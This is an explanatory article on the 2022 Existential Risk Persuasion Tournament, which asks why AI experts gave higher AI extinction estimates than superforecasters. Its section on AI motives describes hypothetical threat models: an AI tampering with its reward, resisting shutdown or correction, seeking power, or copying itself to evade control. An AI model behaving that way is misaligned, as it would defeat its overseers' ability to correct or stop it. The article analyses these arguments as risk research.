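# Why domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave higher AI risk estimates

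## What was the tournament, and how far apart were the experts and the superforecasters on AI?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity's survival, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, ran it from June to October 2022. FRI recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions whose answers were known within a year or two. The participants estimated the chances of various disasters, then spent months trying to persuade one another and revising their estimates. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster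 gave a 0.38% chance.

### Why FRI ran it

Ordinary forecasting tournaments score forecasts against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If an event doesn't occur, a 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 5% forecast scores 0.0025. Over a few hundred questions, careful forecasters end up with clearly better scores than careless ones.

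Human extinction by 2100 does not fit this scheme, because the outcome won't be known for decades and nobody would be left to receive a prize if it happened. A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described a trade-off between rigour and relevance: short-run questions can be scored clearly but may reveal little about the end of the century, while the most important questions are hard to score. (Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, pioneered the study of superforecasters.) The three researchers proposed asking both kinds of question together and finding another way to score the long-run ones. They also wanted to reward explanations, since a probability alone persuades few people and gives policymakers little to act on.

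An obvious objection to their proposal was that forecasting accuracy falls quickly towards chance over long horizons, so a tournament about 2100 might measure nothing. Karger and colleagues largely accepted that accuracy declines this way. They expected the useful participants to be people who update their forecasts well over one to five years, and thought even that much foresight was worth having. They did not claim to know whether specialists or generalists would be better at this, and the XPT compared the two groups.

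### Who took part

The public call for participants asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Two analysts then independently sorted the applicants using their publication records and work history. When they disagreed, a third rater decided after a group discussion. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that accompanied the 2023 report, wanted more information about the experts. How well the experts represent their fields is a separate question.

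Most of the experts worked in academic departments, research labs or think tanks, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), which uses the XPT's pandemic forecasts. FRI also divided the experts by field. On the AI questions, "domain expert" means one of the roughly 30 AI experts. The other 50 or so specialized in other fields, such as nuclear weapons, or studied existential risk in general, and FRI counts their AI forecasts separately. The expert figure of 3% is therefore the median answer of 29 people, while the superforecaster figure is the median of 88.

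### Four stages

Participants first submitted forecasts on their own. They then joined online teams of either all superforecasters or all experts, discussed the questions, and could update their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two groups debated and forecast again. Finally, each merged team saw other teams' forecasts and discussion, and its members could revise their forecasts once more.

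The order of the stages gave each group time to develop its case before meeting the other, and let FRI see when opinions changed. If experts had facts that superforecasters lacked, the superforecasters' forecasts should have shifted in the third stage, when the groups first met. If personalities had kept a mixed team from agreeing, its forecasts could still have changed in the fourth. Avital Morris, writing with FRI about its plans for later tournaments, reports that the organisers had expected debate to make the forecasts converge, but that the two groups ended nearly as far apart on AI extinction as they began.

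Participants wrote more than five million words of discussion across the tournament. Each team also wrote a "rationale" for its questions, summarizing its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. According to Clancy, participants typically put in dozens of hours. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so every number below predates most people's first use of a capable language model.

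### How FRI paid for forecasts about 2100

FRI used three kinds of reward. For questions about 2024 and 2030, it promised prizes for accuracy, to be paid once the answers were known. It also offered prizes for good rationales, to encourage participants to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts. For years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, paying people for predicting what other participants would say.

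Suppose a question asks for the chance of some disaster by 2100. Each participant gives three numbers: their own estimate, a guess at the superforecasters' median, and a guess at the experts' median. When the forecasts are in, the superforecasters' median turns out to be 1% and the experts' 8%. One participant had guessed 2% and 7%, and so missed by one percentage point each time. Another had guessed 6% and 20%, and missed by five points and twelve. The first gets the better score, and FRI can work it out as soon as the round closes. (The formula here is simplified, but the principle is the same.)

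Karger and colleagues use game theory to explain why this would encourage accuracy about the world, and not just about other people's opinions. In their version, the organisers split skilled forecasters at random into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. If the teams cannot collude, and everyone expects everyone else to study the question carefully, the best guess at what the other team will conclude is whatever a careful study of the question supports. No one can gain by being the only one to depart from that strategy, so it is an equilibrium. The organisers have to rule out other equilibria, such as one in which both teams skip the work and write down a round number.

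The XPT departed from that design in a way that matters for AI. Participants predicted the medians of two groups whose leanings differed and, after months of discussion, were known. In the example above, the participant with the better score might personally believe that the risk is 30%, but the score depends only on how accurately they predicted the two medians. The incentive to get one's own long-run estimate right was therefore indirect, and rested on the hope that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting events.

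The accuracy prizes gave forecasters little reason to be precise about the rarest events. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, 200 times the median superforecaster's 0.0001%. Yet if humanity survives through 2030, the Brier penalties for the two forecasts will differ by only about 0.00000004. Karger and colleagues had listed this problem before the tournament started, noting that a scoring rule has to give people a reason to care about distinctions far below 1% and that few people have practice making them.

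### What counted as a catastrophe

The XPT asked about two AI outcomes, catastrophe and extinction. An AI catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. With a world population of eight billion, that is over 800 million people, more than ten times the death toll of the Second World War. AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the global population below 5,000.

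Under these thresholds, an AI-assisted attack that killed 500 million people would not count as a catastrophe, and neither would the gradual loss of 10% of humanity over thirty years. If 6,000 people survived a disaster, it would not count as extinction.

The largest omission from the XPT's definitions is loss of control without mass death. Many people who worry about AI fear a future in which AI systems hold power permanently and humans live on with no say in what happens. The philosopher Toby Ord counts such a future as an existential catastrophe in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, because he defines the term as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 10% over the following century. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, warns that Ord's figure is not directly comparable with the XPT's, because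 his definition is broader and his period runs to 2120. A participant could have been deeply worried about AI and still have given low probabilities on both XPT questions.

### The AI forecasts

The medians below come from Hadshar. FRI preferred medians because a few answers close to 0% or 100% have little effect on them. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Outcome | By end of | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
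|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.34 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.07 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.62 |

The median expert's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was nearly eight times the median superforecaster's, at one chance in 33 against one in 263. The gap in percentage points was under three, as the last two columns show. Both expected humanity to survive, with the median expert putting the chance of avoiding extinction by AI this century at 97% and the median superforecaster at 99.6%. The ratio is the better guide for weighing what prevention is worth, because the expected number of deaths scales with the probability, so the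 expert estimate implies nearly eight times as many.

The ratio of the experts' estimates to the superforecasters' is very large for 2030 and shrinks over longer horizons, while the gap in percentage points grows. The groups disagree partly about timing. The superforecasters place more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk after 2050 (0.35 of 0.38 points), compared with a little under two-thirds for the experts (1.9 of 3).

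A rough calculation suggests that most of the gap for 2100 comes from disagreement over how likely an AI catastrophe was in the first place. Nearly any AI extinction would pass through a catastrophe first, so dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe estimates how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The result is 25% for the experts and about 18% for the superforecasters, though these are ratios of medians and may not match any actual person's beliefs. The groups differed much more, by a factor of nearly six, over how likely AI was to kill 800 million people at all. For 2050, the ratios are further apart, at 22% for the experts and about 4% for the superforecasters.

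### Were the experts higher only on AI?

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute says the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points.

The experts' median estimate for extinction by nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, and the superforecasters' was 0.074%. The gap is only about half a percentage point, but the experts' estimate is 7.4 times as high, almost the same ratio as for AI. Both groups put extinction by AI at about five times the probability of extinction by nuclear war, so they agreed fairly well on how the two dangers compare but disagreed on how likely both were. Participants who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pandemics and nuclear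 weapons, so some of the AI gap probably has nothing to do with AI.

For catastrophe, however, superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI, giving them a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, against 2.13% for AI. For pandemics, Clancy reports medians on a lower threshold, the death of more than 1% of the world's population within five years. The experts put the chance of a genetically engineered pathogen causing this by 2100 at 10.25% and the superforecasters at 4%. For any other pathogen, the figures were 8.14% and 3.62%. The experts' estimates were two to three times the superforecasters' for both kinds of pathogen and for catastrophe from all causes, but 5.6 times as high for AI catastrophe. The pandemic comparison is loose because the thresholds differ, but a general habit of giving higher numbers would not by itself explain a gap about twice as wide on AI as on pandemics.

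## What reasons were given for the higher estimates?

Most of the recorded reasons come from rationales written by the teams, who rarely named anyone and instead attributed points to "forecasters assigning higher probabilities" or, in one team's case, "the pessimists". By then most teams included both experts and superforecasters, so some of the people giving higher estimates may have been superforecasters. Hadshar collected AI arguments from nine teams, but the passages only occasionally identify an expert as the source. The rationales therefore record how mixed teams presented the case for higher estimates, but not how much each argument affected anyone's forecast.

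The arguments for higher estimates require that powerful AI arrives, that it has both a way and a reason to kill on a huge scale, and that people fail to stop it. A forecaster has to find all of these fairly plausible to give a high estimate, because serious doubt about one or two is enough to make it low.

### Will powerful AI arrive this century?

Forecasters with higher estimates cited AI models from the previous two or three years. One team noted that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. Another team listed four systems that between them wrote text and code, solved mathematics problems and made images. The team argued that ten years earlier, most researchers would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022.

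They also cited the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing methods will lead to AGI if developers keep adding computing power and data. If it is true, AGI's arrival date depends mostly on money and hardware, which are easier to project than scientific discoveries.

Forecasters who gave low estimates thought at least one necessary discovery had yet to be made. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the argument that earlier approaches to AI also improved quickly and then reached their limits. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so a trend line drawn during the fast phase can't show where the limit is. Other forecasters noted that most human behaviour has never been digitized, so many tasks have no training data. They also noted that spending on training could not keep multiplying once it approached the total budgets of the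 largest companies.

Forecasters with lower estimates also pointed to past hype. People have been predicting human-level AI for about 75 years, and several teams mentioned failed predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. This is a fair reason to discount confident dates. But other forecasters in the tournament pointed out that AI had recently been passing milestones earlier than expected. Overprediction in the 1960s is weak evidence about more recent forecasts, which had underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions, on AI and other risks, that resolved by mid-2025.

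### Could it kill that many people?

Forecasters with higher estimates named several broad ways AI could cause mass death, including disease, existing weapons and disrupted supply chains. They added that a very capable AI might invent technologies nobody has thought of. This argument is hard to rebut, but it's also hard to estimate how likely such inventions are.

Forecasters with low estimates replied that people would fight back. To act without human help, an AI would need chip factories, mines and robots, and one team expected the world's major militaries to attack these while the AI was still trying to secure them. Another team argued that inventing a new weapon takes a lot of laboratory work, however intelligent the inventor. One team also said AI could strengthen defences, for example by speeding up vaccine design, but conceded that producing vaccines at scale would take time.

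One team reported that the most common objection to extinction in particular was how hard it would be to kill almost everyone. Another team estimated that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people, twice the XPT's extinction threshold, belong to tribes with no outside contact. A third team argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons, since neither could threaten it.

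Forecasters with higher estimates argued that an AI might not need to hunt people down to cause human extinction. It could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else, such as cooling the climate because computers run better in the cold. This avoids the logistical problem of hunting people down, but it requires an AI powerful enough to remake the whole environment.

The remote-populations argument is much weaker against catastrophe. Killing 10% of humanity doesn't require reaching the Sahara or the forests of Papua New Guinea, because far more than 800 million people live in cities. A forecaster could accept the argument completely and still give catastrophe a 12% chance.

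The median AI expert seems to have already accepted much of the argument that an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Estimates of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction imply that about three-quarters of catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 people alive. If the experts had lowered the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction from 25% to the superforecasters' 18%, their extinction estimate would have fallen only to about 2.1%. That is still more than five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. To get from 12% to 0.38% on this argument alone, the experts would have had to believe that only one AI catastrophe in 32 would cause extinction.

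### Why would it want to?

In its rationale, one team credited its AI expert with part of an argument about an AI's motives. The argument starts from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by giving it a numerical reward for doing what they want. The reward is meant to represent the task, but a sufficiently capable system might find a way to change the number directly, perhaps by altering the software that calculates it. The team thought that in most plausible scenarios this would take the AI less effort than earning the reward as intended.

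The AI expert argued that people who noticed the tampering would probably want to reprogram the system or shut it down, and that the AI would know this. It could protect its reward only by making sure people couldn't do either. The expert concluded that an AI that did this would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

This argument doesn't require the AI to hate anyone, so the common reply that AI systems are unlikely to have "ill intent" doesn't refute it. The team that gave this reply also suggested that an AI would be more likely to control people than destroy them, since people are useful. This second reply is a better answer to the XPT's questions, which counted only deaths, but it would reassure few people who worry about losing control.

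Low forecasters also asked why an AI would compete with humans for the Earth's resources when space has far more. This objection applies to a different argument from the same team, that an AI maximizing its reward would need ever more computing power and might use up what humans need to live. It doesn't apply to the expert's argument, because people on Earth could still switch the AI off even if it used resources in space.

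The expert's argument has weak points. The expert assumes that training produces a system that pursues the reward itself, but it might instead produce one that pursues the task, or one with habits that happened to earn reward. The expert also assumes that the system plans far enough ahead to take a later shutdown into account. And an AI might avoid shutdown by hiding, or by copying itself to other computers, without killing anybody.

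Even if events go as the expert feared, the AI's enemies are the people who could interfere with it, such as engineers, governments and armies. Isolated tribes couldn't, so the argument supports catastrophe better than extinction, and the team recorded it under the catastrophe question.

### Would people be able to stop it?

Forecasters with high estimates gave three reasons for doubting that people would keep control of AI. The first was speed. An AI that is good at AI research could design a better AI, which could design a better one still. One team guessed that this loop would start after another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms. That range spans a factor of ten billion, so it is little help in predicting a date. Speed matters to the rest of the case because defence and regulation take time. If the jump is sudden, as another team argued,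 developers may get very few attempts at making a powerful system safe.

Hadshar lists no counterarguments on this point. The closest is an argument about AI development in general. Some forecasters with low estimates argued that governments, criminals and protesters will all have reasons to attack AI systems, by corrupting their training data or sabotaging their data centres, and that these attacks could slow progress or occasionally reverse it.

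High forecasters also believed that safety research was falling behind AI's capabilities. One team cited the 2022 results of a forecasting tournament run by Hypermind, a prediction company, in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team called this an isolated data point. Low forecasters replied that safety was a growing field, that AI systems could help to check one another, and that people tend to underestimate defences when they have no past cases to go on. Even if all of that is true, the gap could still widen if capabilities improve faster than safety.

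Finally, high forecasters expected people to hand over control voluntarily, because AI would run important systems more efficiently. Two teams disagreed about whether militaries would use AI in nuclear decisions. One said they would, because they wanted to decide faster after a suspected attack. The other thought nuclear warfare involves such long delays that faster decisions would add no benefit, so nobody would take the risk. Low forecasters also expected regulation if AI became dangerous. High forecasters doubted this, and one team added that a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

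### Carlsmith's calculation

According to one participant, the tournament's question documents also mentioned an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The participant wrote this in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a reader copied the comment beneath Hadshar's post. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the case more systematically, dividing it into six premises about the period up to 2070. It gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying these gives the probability that all six are true.

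| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
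| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives a more general account of motive than the AI expert does. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, more power will usually help, and so will staying switched on. An AI with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to resist correction whether or not it had tampered with its reward. His argument also doesn't depend on sudden self-improvement, although he thinks rapid progress would leave less time to fix mistakes.

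Carlsmith's 40% figures allow for several of the low forecasters' replies. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before anyone puts a system into use, and expects companies to worry about liability and public anger. He also thinks early failures could lead to recalls, new laws or bans, much as nuclear accidents turned some countries away from nuclear power.

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's first four premises gives about 14%, close to the experts' 12% for catastrophe, and his final 5% is not far from their 3% for extinction. His estimate may have served as an anchor, but he was estimating different things. The 14% is for AI doing a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen with few deaths, and the 5% is for humanity permanently losing power, which could happen without extinction. His period also ends thirty years before the XPT's.

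Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can push an estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability and struggle to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. The disaster could also happen even if one of the premises is false. On the other hand, he suspects that stories as specific as this one usually turn out wrong, and he says he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it. In May 2022, a month before the tournament opened, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

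The table shows which disagreements would matter most. Someone certain that the necessary AI will exist by 2070 would raise the first premise to 100%, which would increase the final figure only to 7.9%. Keeping Carlsmith's view of when AI will arrive but lowering each of the two 40% premises, on the difficulty of building safe systems and on failures growing out of control, to 10% would reduce the result to 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' median for extinction. Two moderately more optimistic judgments about safety and correction can therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the XPT, even between people who agree about timing.

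### How much of the gap is about timing?

In a closing survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction, assuming that AGI, or TAI, had arrived by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. TAI meant a year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous high. The survey provides a rough test because, if the groups disagreed only about when such AI would come, their answers to these questions should have matched.

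The extinction figures below come from Hadshar's analysis of the risk forecasts, and the arrival probabilities come from Hadshar's analysis of timelines. The top row covers only people who answered the survey, so its medians are lower than the 3% and 0.38% medians for the full groups.

| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
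| Extinction by 2100 if AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100 if TAI by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200 if TAI by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |
| AGI by 2070 | 20% | 13% | 1.5 |
| TAI by 2070 | 15% | 3.75% | 4 |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk from AI was about nine times the superforecasters'. This gap combines two differences: the experts thought AGI about 1.5 times as likely, and extinction six times as likely if AGI came. On this measure, most of the gap concerns what happens after AGI arrives. For TAI, the two groups disagreed more about whether it would arrive. The experts thought TAI four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction three times as likely if it happened.

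Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, held a view somewhere between these. A commenter on Hadshar's post quotes him guessing that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become.

The survey can't support much more precision than that. Its median extinction estimates for AI experts come from 21 people in the top row and 23 in the others, so a few different answers could change them noticeably. FRI didn't pay survey respondents for accuracy. They responded between November 2022 and February 2023, and ChatGPT was released during that period.

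A bigger problem is that the conditional questions asked only for the probability of "human extinction", whereas the tournament's question named AI as the cause and set a population threshold. The answers assuming AGI were 6% and 1%, exactly the medians that experts and superforecasters had given in the tournament for extinction from all causes. (The 6% came from experts in every field, so the groups don't match perfectly.) The superforecasters' apparent jump from 0.225% to 1% may therefore partly reflect nuclear war, pandemics and other causes that the tournament's AI question excluded.

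Some of the answers also contradict each other. The survey separately asked for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year at any time before 2100. This is how TAI was defined, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower than the probability of TAI by 2070. But the AI experts' median was 5% for 2100, after they had given 15% for 2070. The superforecasters were inconsistent by a smaller amount, giving 3% for 2100 and 3.75% for 2070. If the experts' 5% is closer to what they believed, the fourfold disagreement about TAI mostly disappears.

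Forecasts from the tournament suggest that disagreement about when or whether advanced AI would arrive mattered less than the TAI figures imply. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a set of tests that included a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert 2046. Another asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The AI experts gave a 46% chance that he would by 2050, and the superforecasters 20.5%. Those estimates differ by a factor of a little over two, while the groups' estimates of extinction from AI by 2050 differed by a factor of 37. For 2100, the two groups gave 87% and 75% to Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, but superforecasters who thought AGI would probably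 arrive this century and still put AI extinction at 0.38% can't have been relying mainly on missing breakthroughs.

The superforecasters may have expected the harm itself to come later. Their median estimate of the risk given AGI tripled from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Someone who expects AGI in the 2060s, and expects people to keep it under control for several decades after that, would answer this way. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study of the dispute, also found that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods.

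## How much weight do the experts' higher numbers bear?

The experts' estimates might be high for reasons unrelated to the arguments, such as who signed up for the tournament and how FRI asked its questions. If so, their 3% median is weaker evidence about AI risk than it looks.

### Who signed up

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the 2023 report that a reader quoted in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers of the century. Some of the experts may have entered their field because they were already worried about its dangers, and a survey of such people would show a lot of concern whether or not the danger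 was real. The 42% covers experts in every field, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower.

FRI cautions in the report that its experts are not representative of their fields. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, called them a "convenience sample" in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI recruited them by writing to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asking its contacts to forward the invitation, then chose from about 500 applicants. Karger would have preferred to sample from a defined list, as the research group AI Impacts does when it surveys researchers who have published computer science papers.

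Selection could also have made the experts less worried than their colleagues. Karger suspected that some of the most worried people stayed away because they would rather spend fifty hours reducing the risks than forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers. If others declined for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the true gap between experts and superforecasters is wider than FRI measured.

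The experts also don't appear to have copied effective altruism's best-known estimates. Ord, a prominent effective altruist, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over the next century. The experts' median for extinction from nuclear war, a narrower outcome, was 0.55%, more than five times as high. On AI they gave a lower figure than Ord, 3% compared with his 10%, though his broader definition accounts for some of the difference.

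The mix of experts still matters a great deal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, who rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The sample had only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, and nine in ten of the people Field emailed didn't reply. But if the real differences are close to this large, replacing a handful of safety researchers with engineers could noticeably change the median of a group of 29.

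The least worried people in Field's survey also knew the least about safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea behind Carlsmith's account of motive, that power is useful for almost any goal. The survey is compatible with two explanations. People may become worried when they learn the argument, in which case the XPT experts' higher estimates partly reflect knowledge that other researchers lack. Or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it.

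Concern about AI is also common among researchers chosen without regard to their interest in risk. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave catastrophic outcomes from AI more than a 10% chance. The survey's wording differs from the XPT's, so the numbers aren't comparable, but selection is unlikely to explain all of the XPT experts' concern.

Chance variation in who took part is a smaller problem. FRI calculated 95% confidence intervals for its medians. For extinction from all causes, the top of the interval was about three times the bottom for domain experts and about twice for superforecasters. These intervals estimate how much a median would vary if FRI drew more people from the same pool, but they don't correct for a biased pool.

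Outside reviewers have asked for more statistical inference. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the 2023 report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, appeared in 2025. The Unjournal then had an AI model, Claude, compare the two versions with the evaluators' suggestions. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, The Unjournal reported that some changes seemed to answer the evaluators, but that the journal version did not meet several major requests, including the one for more statistical inference. It added that Claude or the evaluators might be mistaken.

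### How FRI asked

The tournament's question documents listed earlier estimates of AI risk, including Carlsmith's, that clustered near 5%. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to give an answer close to it, an effect called anchoring. The experts' 3% is much closer to 5% than the superforecasters' 0.38% is, so the documents may have raised the experts' answers.

But the superforecasters read the same documents, so anchoring on the estimates in them could explain the gap only if the experts trusted those estimates more. The experts may have had good reasons to. Anyone who looked further would have found a wide range of anchors, since the outside estimates Hadshar collected run from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%.

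A survey of the public gives more reason to doubt these estimates. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the same probabilities, and their medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, such as 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI estimate dropped by a factor of 600,000, although FRI told the respondents nothing new about AI.

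FRI had changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment couldn't show which caused the drop. Later work suggests that the examples mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the new lowest one. They may have meant "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind. If so, 1 in 30 million is no more accurate than 2%, because both express the same vague opinion.

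Well-informed people can be just as vague. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

Comparisons can also push estimates up. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one example, but it suggests that suitable comparisons might improve estimates of rare events. Extinction is a harder case because it has no past frequency to check against.

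An FRI employee, replying to a reader in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts had settled views before they arrived and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be huge. If a different format had cut the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their median would have been about 1 in 33,000. By September 2024, FRI had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

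This problem casts more doubt on the size of both groups' estimates than on the ratio between them. If asking for percentages had inflated every answer tenfold, the experts' median would still be eight times the superforecasters'. Correcting for the inflation would reduce that ratio only if the experts' answers were inflated more, which is possible, since experts have less practice with small probabilities.

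### Fear of AI and fear of everything else

The correlation between participants' estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war has several possible causes. Some people may believe that civilization is fragile and that governments respond badly to new dangers, which would raise all their estimates. Others may use higher numbers to mean "unlikely". In either case, the AI experts' estimates would partly reflect an outlook or habit that didn't come from studying AI.

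Karger offered Rodriguez and Harris a more favourable explanation. Someone who expects AI to help people build biological weapons, or to make nuclear war more likely, should give higher estimates for all three risks. He thought the XPT data could not separate real links between the risks from general optimism or pessimism. Forecasts about asteroids and volcanoes might help distinguish them, because AI doesn't make those more likely. If people who feared AI also gave unusually high estimates for asteroids, temperament or a habit of giving high numbers would be the better explanation.

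### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

FRI paid participants for predicting the two groups' medians, a method called reciprocal scoring. The results seem to support the lower estimates, since people with better scores in both groups gave lower risk estimates. Hadshar reports medians for the top fifth of each group.

| Risk from AI by 2100 | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters |
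|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 3% | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.088% |

The top fifth of AI experts gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, which is below the superforecasters' median. But this group had only five members, so its median is one person's estimate, the third-highest of the five. The same five people gave a higher median for catastrophe than the superforecasters did.

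Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment that supports the method for short-range questions. FRI divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. It paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave the third no reward for either. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. So paying people to predict skilled forecasters' answers can make their own forecasts more accurate. Nobody has been able to test whether the people who do this best are also right about 2100.

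In the XPT, a high score for predicting each group's median may have reflected familiarity with superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' median, and the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting their own group's median. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. An expert who knew that community, or who thought like its members, would have had the same advantage. People also tend to assume that others agree with them, so an expert who believed the risk was 0.3% would probably have guessed closer to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% than one who believed it was 10%. That would link low estimates to high scores even if the low estimates were wrong.

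### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

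| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

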